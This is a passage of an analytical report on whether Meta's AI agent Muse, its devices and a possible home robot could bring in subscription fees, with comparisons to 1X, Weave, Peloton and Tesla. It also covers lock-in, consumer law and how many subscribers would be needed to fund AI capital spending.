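Simpler robots have already exposed this kind of information. Sidley writes that the US government based its finding partly on a security flaw, discovered in 2026, that exposed camera feeds and interior maps from thousands of household robots. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) stresses that the finding relied on documented incidents as well as possible future risks. O'Neal, writing for the legal site FindLaw, adds that both companies and hackers have used robot vacuums to spy, eavesdrop and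 map houses. None of these cases is evidence that a maker used such data to sell advertising.

The FCC's restrictions would do little about the critics' main concern, because they depend on where a company makes a robot and do not limit what an American company may collect with it. If Meta built a robot in the United States with enough American parts, the robot could have the same cameras and microphones without falling under the listing.

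**How the data could earn money.** The most familiar method would be better-targeted advertising. A company that knew a family's sofa was worn out could charge furniture shops more to reach that family. Meta could also earn commissions. If a robot detected that the detergent was running out and Muse ordered more, the retailer might pay Meta for the sale. Commissions are the more likely method for Muse, because it carries no advertising and Alexandr Wang said Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce.

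Meta could also use the recordings to improve its robots. Homes vary, so video of a robot trying to open thousands of different cupboards would be useful training material. Meta was already working on this kind of learning in June 2025, when, according to PYMNTS, it introduced a model meant to help robots and other AI agents predict how the physical world will respond to their actions. Better software would be worth more to licensees and subscribers, so the data would support the other ways of making money rather than replace them.

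Meta says it keeps Muse conversations and users' stored data out of its advertising systems, but by default it can use people's queries to train its models.

Taken at face value, the policy contradicts the advertising explanation for Muse as it now operates, though Meta could change the policy. It would still allow Meta to earn commissions on purchases, since that wouldn't require sending conversations to its advertising systems.

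The policy is even less informative about a robot, because Meta wrote it for an agent that works through messages and websites. The advertising rule would appear to cover video that the robot stored on the user's virtual machine, but it might not cover video that Meta kept in a separate system for robots. It is also unclear whether video of someone's kitchen would count as a "query" that Meta could use for training. A robot that processed video on its own chip could avoid sending much of it to Meta, but the reports on Max do not describe how the robot handles recordings.

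Meta has promised a confidential version of Muse whose contents it could not read, which could provide better evidence than a written policy. If Meta offered the same protection on a robot, household recordings would lose most of their value for advertising, and Meta would have a stronger reason to charge the owner instead.

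## How the argument fits Meta's record in consumer hardware

The subscription argument fits Meta's recent behaviour better than its longer record. Meta has sold its own devices to the public for about ten years, and none of the consumer devices it launched before 2026 needed a monthly fee to work. In 2026 it capped use of one feature of its smart glasses and charged for more time. It also released a pocket device whose mobile connection is free only for the first year.

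The table gives US launch prices for the basic version of each device.

| Device | Launch price | Evidence of a hardware subsidy | Income after the sale | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portal (2018) | $199 | No firm evidence | Some data for advertising | Discontinued in 2022 |
| Quest 2 (2020) | $299 | Zuckerberg's stated policy | A share of app sales, an optional games subscription | Newer Quests on sale, no successor announced |
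| Ray-Ban Meta (2023) and Oakley Meta (2025) | $299 and $399 | No firm evidence | Data, and since mid-2026 an optional subscription | On sale |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display (2025) | $799 | A reported cut in Meta's margin | Data | On sale |
| Muse Charm (2026) | $299 | A free year of 5G | Possibly a mobile fee from the second year | On sale since 1 December |

### Portal

Portal is the closest precedent for a Meta robot because it put a camera in people's homes. Facebook, as Meta was then called, launched it in November 2018 as a screen for video calls, with a camera that followed people around the room. Portal had no subscription. Facebook at first said it would not use Portal data to target ads, but then told the news site Recode that it might use the length and frequency of calls to help choose the ads people saw elsewhere.

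The timing was poor because earlier that year Facebook had acknowledged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on up to 87 million of its users. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, connects this history with Meta's current plans for AI in the home. Meta stopped making Portal for households in 2022, briefly aimed it at businesses, and then dropped it altogether. Reuters reported that Bosworth told employees the business market would take too long and cost too much to enter.

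Portal is weak evidence against the subscription argument. Meta had a device in people's kitchens for four years and never charged a monthly fee. But Portal mostly made video calls, which people could already make free on a phone, so Meta had little to charge for. An agent that runs errands or a robot that cleans would give Meta more to charge for.

### Quest headsets

Quest, Meta's line of virtual reality headsets, is the clearest case of a hardware subsidy. Meta launched the Quest 2 in October 2020 at $299, which was $100 less than the original Quest. At its Connect conference a year later, Zuckerberg said Meta planned to sell its devices at cost or at a subsidy so that more people could have them. But in August 2022 Meta raised the price of the Quest 2 by $100, citing the cost of making and shipping it.

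Meta expected to earn the money back from software. It takes 30% of most sales in the headset's app store, and in 2023 it added an optional games subscription, now called Horizon+. Meta said customers had spent more than $2 billion on Quest games and apps by September 2023. A 30% share of that would be $600 million, although Meta kept more than 30% of sales of games made by its own studios. In June 2021 the company, then called Facebook, also announced a test of ads in a VR shooting game, but the developer pulled out within a week after players complained.

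Meta sold Quest headsets cheaply in the hope of earning from them later, which supports half of the subscription argument. But owners mostly bought individual games, and they could stop buying them and still use the headset.

Recurring income from Quest also seems to have stayed small. On Meta's October 2025 earnings call, finance chief Susan Li predicted that fourth-quarter revenue at Reality Labs would be lower than a year earlier, mainly because Meta had launched the Quest 3S headset in late 2024 and had no new headset in 2025 (Meta, 2025). A division with a large income from subscriptions or app sales would depend less on having a new device to sell each Christmas.

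Meta has since moved away from cheap headsets. Its Reality Labs revenue fell again in the third quarter of 2026 because Quest sales declined, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would release new VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs", and the company has not announced another Quest. Its next VR product is a pair of lightweight glasses connected by cable to a separate computer, due in spring 2027 at $1,299.99. That is more than four times the Quest 2's launch price, and a company still trying to get VR into as many homes as possible would probably have charged less.

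### Smart glasses

Meta makes its smart glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. The partnership makes a hardware subsidy harder to arrange, because EssilorLuxottica has to earn money from eyewear and gets nothing from Meta's advertising. Meta came closest to a subsidy with the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in one lens and comes with a wristband that detects hand movements. Bloomberg reported shortly before the launch that Meta had cut the planned price from $1,000 or more to about $800 by accepting a lower margin, though that is different from selling at or below cost.

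The glasses have sold much better than Portal did. UploadVR's *Meta Reality Labs revenue up as retailers stock Quest 3S* reported that Ray-Ban Meta sales more than tripled in 2025 compared with the same period of 2024. Meta got data from the glasses as well as whatever it made on the hardware. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with Meta AI, its general assistant, to personalise advertising in most countries. TechCrunch reported that this could include what people say to the assistant through their glasses. Meta AI, the older assistant, is less private than Muse in this respect.

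In mid-2026 Meta began charging for heavier use of Conversation Focus, a smart glasses feature that turns down background noise so the wearer can more easily hear the person in front of them. Sood (2026), in *Meta now wants you to pay for this smart glasses feature*, reported on 1 July that Meta had capped the feature at three hours a month. A Meta One subscription at $19.99 a month raises the cap to 15 hours, which is still only about half an hour a day.

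The cap on free use of Conversation Focus is the strongest evidence for the subscription argument in Meta's record, because the feature runs entirely on the glasses. It doesn't need an internet connection, and extra hours should cost Meta almost nothing. Neither computing costs, which Alexandr Wang cited for the paid Muse plans, nor a shortage of capacity can explain the cap. Meta told The Verge that most people use the feature for far less than three hours a month and that the subscription is for power users. If so, few people would have to pay, but that doesn't explain why Meta charges them.

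Sood worried that Meta could extend the approach to other features the glasses already have. TechRadar, which later published Ulanoff's column, raised the same worry in *How can we now trust Meta won’t paywall any AI glasses feature?* The cap also resembles, on a small scale, a robot's chores starting to require a paid plan. But the cap has little effect on most owners, because the glasses still take photos, play music and answer questions without a subscription, and Conversation Focus is free for up to two hours a month.

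### Muse Charm and the reported pendant

Meta has not released a product under the name of the AI pendant described in earlier press reports. The closest product is Muse Charm, a small rounded square that can be carried in a pocket or on a chain, according to Telecompaper's *Meta launches Muse Charm AI dongle in US with Verizon*. Its owner can ask Muse to draft emails, take notes or work on longer tasks in the background.

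It is unclear whether the Charm grew out of the pendant project, though the dates are consistent with it. Meta bought Limitless, a startup that made a pendant for recording conversations, in December 2025. In October 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that the Charm would have gone from concept to product in less than a year, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

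The Charm went on sale on 1 December at $299 with a year of free mobile service. The free year starts when the buyer first activates the device, which must happen by the end of 2027, and the service is tied to one device and one Meta account. According to *Meta's Muse Charm Goes on Sale at $299* (Hale, 2026), Meta has not published a price for the second year. Sony's terms for the robot dog Aibo also gave no price for service after the included period.

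The Charm resembles Aibo more for the buyer than for the company. Sony's fee paid for Sony's own servers, whereas a fee for the Charm's 5G connection would go at least partly to Verizon, the American mobile operator that supplies it, and Meta might keep very little. Any subscription income the Charm brings Meta will more likely come from owners who use Muse so often that they outgrow the free tier. Being able to reach the agent with one press could well lead people to use it that much.

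The way Meta sells the Charm does not fit the Trojan horse image well. Customers have to ask their Muse agent to buy one (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*), so the first buyers are people who already use Muse, not the reluctant households in the third step of Ulanoff's argument.

Muse may not have reached Meta's other devices yet. According to Axios, the agent worked on phones and the web when it launched in September, with support for the glasses "coming soon", and the list did not include Quest headsets. Meta calls the Charm "the first device made for Muse". It is unclear whether the glasses had gained support by early December, but they will probably get it if they haven't already, because Zuckerberg has said Muse will be the centrepiece of Meta's plans for wearable devices.

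### Independence from Apple and Google

Meta's executives have long said that making hardware would let the company rely less on other companies' platforms, a reason unrelated to monthly fees. In a June 2015 email to colleagues, which later became public, Zuckerberg argued that Facebook was vulnerable on phones because Apple and Google made the main phone platforms. He wanted a stronger position in the next generation of computing, which he expected to be virtual and augmented reality.

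Apple later showed how much damage a platform owner could do. From April 2021 it required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refused, which made Meta's ads harder to target. Dave Wehner, then Meta's finance chief, estimated in February 2022 that the change would cost the company about $10 billion in revenue that year. That is more than five times Reality Labs' annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

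A company that makes its own device decides what its software may do there. It can make its own assistant the default, run it continuously in the background, and use the microphone and camera without another company's permission. That control would be useful to Meta even if no customer paid for a subscription, because it would protect Meta's advertising business.

The Charm fits this motive well. The Straits Times notes that people can use it separately from a smartphone, which the free year of 5G makes possible. A company interested only in subscriptions could have avoided paying for the mobile service and sold more plans through the Muse app.

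A home robot would also fit Meta's record, because neither Apple nor Google has an established platform for home robots. A company that moved early could set the terms for others, and Bosworth's 2025 plan to supply software to other robot makers would be one way to do so.

Independence from Apple and Google could also increase Meta's subscription income. The two companies have commonly taken between 15% and 30% of subscriptions that customers buy through their app stores. On a $20 Muse plan, that would be $3 to $6 a month, which Meta could keep if it sold the plan on its own device. But the two goals favor different pricing. A company that wants to own a platform needs a great many users, so it has reason to keep the basic AI free, while one that mainly wants subscriptions has reason to charge for useful functions. Muse's free tier seems meant to attract users, while the cap on Conversation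 Focus seems meant to bring in fees.

Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay of August 2026 is closer to the first. It describes "personal superintelligence", an AI agent that works for its owner around the clock. According to Osmonbekov, Zuckerberg says his own agent monitors his sleep, watches him exercise and gives him feedback. It also plans recipes for him and his young daughter to bake at weekends, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions as they work. Zuckerberg describes the glasses as a way to talk to the agent while staying "present in the moment". In Osmonbekov's account, the essay is about what the agent would do for people and doesn't mention what they would pay.

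Most of those examples need an agent that can see and hear what is happening in a room, which helps explain why Meta wants devices other than phones, but few need one with hands. The only robot in Osmonbekov's account is one that Zuckerberg and his daughter are designing together. Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, objected to the domestic scenes. She told Fortune that they hand AI the things other people savour, and that most people are trying to find more time with their children. A robot that did the laundry would meet that objection better than glasses that comment on the baking, because it would free up time for parents.

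When Meta set up its humanoid team in February 2025, Bosworth told employees in a memo seen by Reuters that robotics would add value to Meta AI and to the company's mixed and augmented reality programs. So Meta had internally justified the robot as support for its AI well before Muse existed. The memo is compatible with the subscription argument, but a robot can add value to an AI service by supplying data, attracting users or improving the models, and only some of that would bring in fees.

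Meta's silence on robot fees is also only weak evidence that it won't charge any. On the October 2025 call, the analyst Mark Mahaney said Meta usually releases a product, deepens people's use of it and thinks about money later. Zuckerberg said on the same call that it was too early to know what margins Meta's new products would have. Conversation Focus fit Mahaney's description, since Meta released it first and limited free use later.

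### Reality Labs' losses

Reality Labs has never come close to covering its costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an operating loss of $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million, which was down 6% from a year earlier. It spent more than $10 for every dollar of revenue. For now, advertising on Meta's apps, including Facebook and Instagram, covers the loss. The apps made an operating profit of $17.1 billion in the same three months, according to a Chinese summary of the results by 杨 (2026), *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*.

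Reality Labs' cumulative loss depends on the starting date. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put it at nearly $88 billion by the end of June, in a count that appears to begin in late 2020. The third quarter would raise that to about $92 billion. Losses reported in Meta's annual reports since 2019 add up to about $88 billion by the end of 2025, and the first nine months of 2026 bring that total to roughly $100 billion.

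UploadVR points out that much of the loss is long-term investment, and that as of 2022 more than half of the division's spending went on research and development for augmented reality glasses that Meta had not yet launched. Most of this money, then, did not go on selling headsets below cost. The losses show that Meta will spend heavily on devices for years without a return, but we can't work out from them how much it lost on each Quest.

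Meta may be getting less patient with losses at Reality Labs. It expects the division to lose between $18 billion and $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, as spending shifts towards AI, and Zuckerberg told investors that the division should then move towards profitability. The need to shrink the loss gives managers a reason to look for fees, but fees on the present devices would cover little of it. If ten million owners of the glasses each paid $19.99 a month for a year, Meta would collect about $2.4 billion, roughly an eighth of the division's expected loss for 2026. Meta's account of how people use Conversation Focus implies that far fewer would pay.

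### How a robot differs

No Meta device has yet fully matched the pattern that the subscription argument predicts for a robot. Quest hardware was cheap, but its owners paid for games. The glasses now have a paid plan for one AI feature, but there is no good evidence that Meta subsidizes the hardware. The Charm has a modest price and will probably carry a fee from the second year, though the fee may mostly cover the phone network. Portal, the only one of these devices that Meta built to stay in the home, had no fee.

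Meta's recent conduct favours Ulanoff's argument. Meta has twice added a recurring charge to a device or prepared to, both times in the second half of 2026, after it had built up its AI products and begun promising investors smaller hardware losses. Any robot would come later still, so Meta's current practices are a better guide to how it would sell one than the terms on which it sold Portal eight years ago.

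Meta could afford to sell Quest headsets at a discount because the discount on each one was small, but the discount on a robot would be much larger. Suppose a home robot cost Meta $20,000 to make, which is what 1X charges for NEO, and Meta sold it for $16,000. A $20 monthly subscription would take almost 17 years to make up the difference, and a $100 one would take three years and four months, even if running the AI cost nothing. The same subsidy on a million robots would come to $4 billion, more than a quarter of what Meta expects all of Reality Labs to lose in 2027.

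Max would also need more upkeep than glasses. Glasses have almost no moving parts, and an owner can post a broken pair back to the manufacturer. A humanoid has motors in its arms, legs and hands that wear out, and it can fall over. Max reportedly weighs 48 kg, so a technician might have to visit the owner's home to repair it. Meta has no network for home repairs. It would have to build one or pay another company, and a monthly fee would be an obvious way to cover the cost. Owners might accept a fee for repairs more easily than a charge for software, but the money Meta spent on repairs would not be available for data centers.

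## Whether robot owners would be tied to a monthly fee

1X and Weave Robotics, two California companies, already offer home robots for a monthly fee. Both also sell their robots outright, so customers can avoid the subscription. The subscription argument depends on what economists call lock-in, where owners keep paying because stopping would be too expensive, take too much effort or mean losing too much of what the robot can do.

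### What home robots cost

| Robot | Purchase price | Monthly option | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (1X) | $20,000 | $499, six-month minimum | Promised for 2026, with subscription robots later |
| Isaac 1 (Weave) | $7,999 | $449 | Planned for fall 2026, in the US first |
| Voxel (Tuesday Labs) | $20,000, projected | None reported | 2028 or later |
| G1 and H2 (Unitree) | From $13,500 and $29,900 | None reported | On sale, but not as household helpers |
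| Optimus (Tesla) | Not announced | Not announced | Planned for 2027, for industrial use first |

NEO's prices come from 1X's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). Ordinary customers have had a long wait since then. In April, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) said that the first robots off the production line were going to staff, and that some customers would receive theirs in 2026 and others later. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as "upcoming".

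1X took 10,000 orders in five days, but each required only a refundable $200 deposit, according to 1X's order page, *NEO*. The orders are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that people will pay $20,000 for a robot.

Isaac 1 is cheaper than NEO because it has wheels and claws instead of legs and fingers. It picks up dirty clothes, folds clean ones and makes the bed, but it does not load or run the washing machine, according to The Next Web's *Weave’s $7,999 Isaac 1 bets home robots don’t need legs or fingers*. The Gadgeteer's *Weave Isaac 1 Wants Your Laundry Pile This Fall, for $7,999* lists the monthly price and a $250 refundable deposit. Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, has copied 1X's deposit and delivery terms for its robot, Voxel, though it still needs a major hardware redesign, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news.

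The Chinese company UBTech is selling its U1 humanoids, unveiled on 1 July 2026, more for companionship than for housework. According to Fortune, the company says they have "biomimetic skin" and "emotion-driven" AI. Their value to an owner would depend on conversation and appearance, so their price would be a poor guide to the cost of a robot that does chores.

Of the six companies that TechRadar's column names, 1X appears to be the only one that lets households order a robot for chores. Meta has a prototype. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla has started early production of Optimus, but that its first customers would use the robot in industry. Unitree's humanoids go mainly to researchers and developers. Figure presented its Figure 03 in October 2025 as a robot designed for the home, but gave no retail price. Boston Dynamics is preparing its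 Atlas humanoid for factories, starting with those of its owner, Hyundai. The race into the home that Ulanoff describes so far consists mostly of plans, and the companies could still charge in quite different ways.

### What $499 a month pays for

Someone who rented a NEO for $499 a month would pay $19,960 over 40 months, almost exactly the purchase price, and still not own the robot. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* warns that the subscription is "not a payment plan", and Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, calls it a rental fee. According to eWeek, customers either extend the subscription or return the robot when the term ends, so those who stop paying lose the machine as well as its AI.

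People who buy NEO outright have fewer bills. *1X’s NEO Home Robot Launches* reports that buyers get standard support and software updates at no extra charge. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* says they also get a three-year warranty and premium support. 1X estimates that electricity costs less than $1 a day. Buyers would presumably also pay for repairs after the warranty ends.

The 40-month figure is a poor guide to which option is cheaper, because the warranty expires four months before total rent equals the purchase price. A renter would pay $23,952 over four years, so buying would save money over that period only if repairs in the fourth year cost less than $3,952. Nobody yet knows how often a NEO will break down in its fourth year.

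1X does not say how much of the $499 is for the robot and how much is for its AI. One way to estimate the split is to divide the purchase price by the robot's working life in months and subtract the result from $499.

| Working life | Purchase price per month | Left over from $499 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $556 | Nothing (a shortfall of $57) |
| 4 years | $417 | $82 |
| 5 years | $333 | $166 |

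Whatever is left over has to cover repairs, remote help and borrowing costs as well as AI. The estimate is rough, because 1X may build a NEO for much less than $20,000 and so keep more of the rent than the table shows. But the purchase price includes the robot's built-in AI and its updates, with no monthly fee, so most of the $499 rent seems to be for the use of an expensive machine rather than for AI.

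Isaac 1 supports Ulanoff's argument better. It costs 40% as much as NEO to buy but 90% as much to rent, and the total rent exceeds the purchase price in the eighteenth month. If the robot lasts three years, the hardware accounts for $222 of the monthly rent, leaving $227 for everything else. Weave may expect its robots to wear out in less than three years, or it may charge what it thinks people will pay to have their laundry done. Some of the $227 probably also pays for staff, since Weave's robots need human help.

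### How owners could become locked in

The most direct way to tie owners to a monthly fee is to make the robot depend on the company's servers. Such a robot sends audio and video to a data center, where an AI model generates instructions and sends them back. If the company closes the owner's account, the motors still work, but the robot no longer receives the instructions it needs for chores such as putting away plates.

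On-device processing weakens this kind of lock-in. NEO uses Nvidia's Jetson Thor, the same chip reported for Max, and 1X says the chip handles perception, reasoning and decisions "without heavy cloud computing". The robot should therefore keep at least some of its abilities if it loses its connection to 1X.

But a company can charge for software that runs entirely on the customer's own device, as Meta does with extra hours of Conversation Focus on its glasses. Tesla does this on a larger scale with Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, which runs on a computer in the car. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla would stop selling the software for a one-time price after 14 February and offer it only by subscription. In the United States it had cost $8,000 to buy or $99 a month, so a subscriber would take almost seven years to pay the old purchase price. This is the closest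 existing match for Ulanoff's argument, because the customer owns the machine and pays every month for the AI. Tesla also makes a humanoid, Optimus, but has not said that it will charge for it in the same way.

Owners could also come to depend on 1X's human operators. When NEO can't do a chore on its own, its owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely. Early owners may need this often, since a human operator guided NEO through every chore when the Wall Street Journal tried it in October 2025. Owners who lost access to the operators would have a robot that did only the chores it could do alone.

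How much this costs the company depends on how much time operators spend helping the robot. If an operator earns $20 an hour, half an hour of guidance a day would cost about $300 a month, or 60% of NEO's rent. Weave's specialists step in for only five to ten seconds at a time when its earlier robot, Isaac 0, gets stuck on a garment, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. At the same wage, a hundred ten-second corrections would take about 17 minutes and cost less than $6. In either case, a fee that goes mainly to operators' wages does little to fund the AI buildout.

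Owners should also have less need to pay for teleoperation as the software improves, because a robot that can fold every garment doesn't need a remote operator's help with shirts. 1X advertises that NEO's owners can steer the robot themselves with its app and a virtual reality headset, so a relative could stand in for the company's expert, although few people would buy a robot to steer it themselves.

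1X delivers NEO with basic skills and promises new abilities with each software update, so much of what a buyer pays for arrives after the sale, and only 1X can supply it. Many spare parts also have to come from 1X, because it designs and makes its own motors, batteries and tendons, the cords that move the robot's joints. It rates the drives for two million movements under normal load and 100,000 under three times that load. At 2,000 movements a day under normal load, a joint would reach its limit in less than three years.

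Owners can put off a software update more easily than a repair, because a robot with last year's software can still fold laundry, while one with a broken tendon in its hand may not be able to. Independent repair shops would give owners an alternative to the maker's service team if the shops could get the parts. But the maker will probably have little competition until enough homes have humanoids to support such shops.

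A robot becomes more useful as it learns where things go and how the family likes them. NEO's memory, for example, carries over from one conversation to the next. A household that switched to another company's robot would have to teach it everything again, which might take weeks of corrections. That effort could keep owners paying a monthly fee without the company having to disable anything.

Connecting the robot to other devices also makes switching to another robot harder. Koetsier describes a video in which a NEO head with no body, a factory reject, starts a film on the television when asked. Some 1X employees have connected their whole homes to such heads, so replacing the robot would also mean setting up the lights and the television again. But a smart speaker can do most of this for far less than $20,000, which is a problem for anyone selling the complete robot.

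An owner's emotional attachment to a robot could be harder to replace than the robot's map of the kitchen. UBTech's U1 could eventually look like a dead relative, an idea that Ulanoff (2026) rejected as a "hard no" in the headline of *UBTech just introduced its first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot*. Someone living with such a robot might pay almost any fee to keep it running.

**A single permitted agent.** A company could build its robot to take instructions only from its own AI agent. Phone owners can install another company's chatbot, but the robot's owner could not switch to a cheaper or better agent without replacing the robot. Rival agents would be the most effective check on fees, because owners could compare prices without buying another robot. However, those agents would need access to the robot's movement controls. A company might refuse that for commercial reasons, but also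 for sound safety reasons, since an agent's mistake is more dangerous when the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil than when the agent is writing an email.

Cheap robots would also make it harder to tie owners to a monthly fee, because an owner who dislikes one company's fees could more easily replace the robot. But Sacra's *Low Cost Humanoids Shift Competition*, written for investors, argues that low-priced hardware such as Unitree's G1 pushes companies to compete on software and to look for repeat income from services. That supports Ulanoff's account of where the money will be.

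### Whether buying the robot avoids the problem

Someone who buys the robot outright can keep it when the payments stop, but may find it difficult to sell. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) allow only personal, domestic use and forbid buyers to resell NEO. An owner who obeyed the terms and grew tired of the running costs could not recover part of the $20,000 price by selling, as a car owner can, and might keep paying for repairs rather than lose the money.

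The ban may be hard to enforce. The US Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that a company cannot use patent law to control what buyers do with a product after selling it, although it may still have a claim under contract law. 1X could enforce the ban more effectively by refusing to activate a second owner's account. Peloton, which sells exercise bikes with screens for online classes, took a milder approach in August 2024, when it began charging a one-time $95 fee to Americans who subscribed with a second-hand bike.

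1X also reserves the right to change the prices until it accepts payment. At that point, customers will have to agree to separate terms of sale, which could relax the ban on resale or add conditions that the pre-order terms lack.

### What happened to earlier devices

Embodied, a California company, sold Moxie, a small companion robot for children, for $799. In December 2024 it announced that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. Moxie relied on AI models in the cloud for conversation, so it would soon stop talking, and most parents could not expect a refund. Embodied later released OpenMoxie, software that lets owners with some technical skill run a replacement server at home. The hardware could therefore work without Embodied, but owners had to rely on the failing company's goodwill to get the software.

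Humane launched its AI Pin, a wearable assistant, in April 2024 for $699 plus a compulsory $24 monthly fee. On 18 February 2025 it announced that HP was buying most of its assets for $116 million and that the pins would lose their connection ten days later. After that, they could do little more than show their battery level. Humane offered refunds only to customers still within their 90-day return period.

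Both cases show how completely a device can depend on a company's servers. But neither company could keep its service going, which a company must do to lock customers in. Meta has the money to run servers for decades, so its customers would have less reason to fear bankruptcy. They might still fear that Meta would abandon the robot, as it did Portal after four years. The risk that a startup will close may also discourage people from paying it $20,000 in advance and make a rental with a six-month minimum more attractive.

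Peloton's customers accepted a monthly fee on top of expensive hardware. In June 2022 the company raised its main American subscription from $39 to $44 a month. It had just under 3 million paid subscriptions for its equipment at the time and about 2.8 million three years later, when subscriptions brought in about two-thirds of its revenue. In October 2025 it raised the price again, to $49.99.

People can ride a Peloton bike without a subscription, but they lose the classes, which for many were the reason to buy it. Peloton also keeps producing new classes with instructors it hires, so subscribers can see what they are paying for. A robot company would have a harder time justifying another monthly fee for a chore the robot already did last month. Even a fee that customers accept may leave the company with little profit, as Peloton lost about $119 million in the year to June 2025.

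### What the law requires

No general US federal law requires a company to keep a device's servers running, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive conduct. In 2016, it investigated Google's sister company Nest for shutting down the service behind the $300 Revolv smart-home hub. FTC staff warned that disabling a product people had bought could be unfair, but they closed the inquiry without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was offering refunds.

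Buyers often cannot find out before buying a device how long the company will support it. In a November 2024 study of 184 connected products, FTC staff found no such information on the manufacturers' websites for about 89% of them. The staff warned that some of these omissions could break federal law. A company that promised new robot skills through updates, and then charged for them, would run a greater legal risk than one that disclosed the charge before the sale.

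1X plans to expand outside the United States from 2027, and European buyers have more protection. Under a 2019 European Union directive, a seller is generally liable if a digital service included in the sale of a device fails within two years, or within the period the contract promises the service, if that is longer. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Neither law prevents a company from charging for new functions, and buyers would recover little by claiming a refund from a bankrupt startup.

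The EU's Data Act partly addresses the problem of learned knowledge. Since September 2025 it has given people the right to obtain the data their connected devices generate and pass it to another company. The right covers readily available data, such as sensor readings, but generally not the conclusions a company draws from that data through substantial work of its own. A family might therefore be able to take its robot's recordings to a competitor, but not what the company had learned from them about how the household runs.

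### A robot built like Max

This paragraph is inferred from Max's reported parts and how Muse works now. If Meta used the Jetson Thor chip much as 1X does, a robot like Max could walk, recognise objects and perhaps do familiar chores without Meta's servers. It would still need those servers for Muse, which runs in Meta's cloud.

Muse's free tier makes this dependence less severe, because an owner who stopped paying might drop to a limited version of the agent and still have a useful robot. But a robot that sent camera images to Meta all day would probably use far more computing than a person sending messages. The free allowance that Meta expected to satisfy most app users might then be too small for most robot owners, and Meta could collect fees from them without disabling any functions.

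The assistant's knowledge of the household would probably do more to keep customers at Meta than at 1X, because Muse could have learned about the family before the robot arrived. Meta would also have a motive to make the robot work only with Muse. However, Max's movement software is reportedly a separate platform, which might make it technically easier to connect another agent. Meta would have a reason to allow this if it revived its plan to supply other robot makers.

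Owners would depend on Meta or its contractor for repairs as long as no one else stocked the parts. Teleoperation is the least certain route to a monthly fee, since none of the reports about Max mention remote operators. Meta has tested a similar idea, using human contractors for some of Muse's phone calls. But a robot's remote operators would be strangers who could see into the home, and Meta's history with Portal suggests that many customers would object.

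## Whether subscriptions could pay for the AI buildout

If Meta sold a home robot and its owners kept paying a monthly subscription, how much their fees helped pay for the AI buildout would depend on the number of owners and how much Meta was spending on AI.

### What Meta earns and spends

For the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion and an operating profit of $13 billion. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion, or about 98% of the revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Reality Labs accounted for $443 million of the remaining $1.5 billion, so subscriptions and business services on Meta's apps together brought in about $1.1 billion at most. Muse had been available for only three weeks when the quarter ended.

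*Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta's capital expenditure in the same quarter was $34.9 billion, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. The company expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. It spent $72.2 billion in 2025, according to an April article by Gerut (2026). Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, so its forecast implies another $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three months of the year. It expects revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion in those months.

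Meta has given no figure for its capital expenditure in 2027. Susan Li, the finance chief, declined to name one in July, and in October the company was still working on its budget and promised only to keep investing substantially. Melissa Otto, who leads a research team at the data company S&P Global, forecast that the technology industry's capital expenditure would rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's spending grew at the same rate, it would reach about $213 billion in 2027.

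### How many subscribers it would take

The basic sum is short:

*subscribers needed = annual cost ÷ (12 × monthly fee)*

Muse's $20-a-month plan brings in $240 a year per subscriber, so raising $100 billion a year would take about 417 million subscribers. The table repeats the calculation for Muse's $100 plan and for the $499 that 1X charges to rent a NEO. It uses $140 billion, the midpoint of Meta's forecast, as the company's cost for 2026.

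| Annual cost | At $20 a month | At $100 a month | At $499 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 417 million | 83 million | 17 million |
| $140 billion (Meta, 2026) | 583 million | 117 million | 23 million |
| $790 billion (technology industry, 2026) | 3.3 billion | 658 million | 132 million |

The bottom row is closest to Ulanoff's claim because he wrote about the AI sector as a whole. The industry would need about two-fifths of the world's population to subscribe at $20 a month, or about as many robot subscriptions at $499 a month as there are households in the United States.

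### What the simple sum leaves out

Depreciation makes the target look smaller, because a company spreads the price of a server over its expected life instead of subtracting it all from profit in the year of purchase. Since January 2025, Meta has assumed that most of its servers last five and a half years. If all of the $140 billion went on equipment with that life, it would reduce profit by about $25 billion a year. Subscriptions from 106 million people on the $20 plan could cover that.

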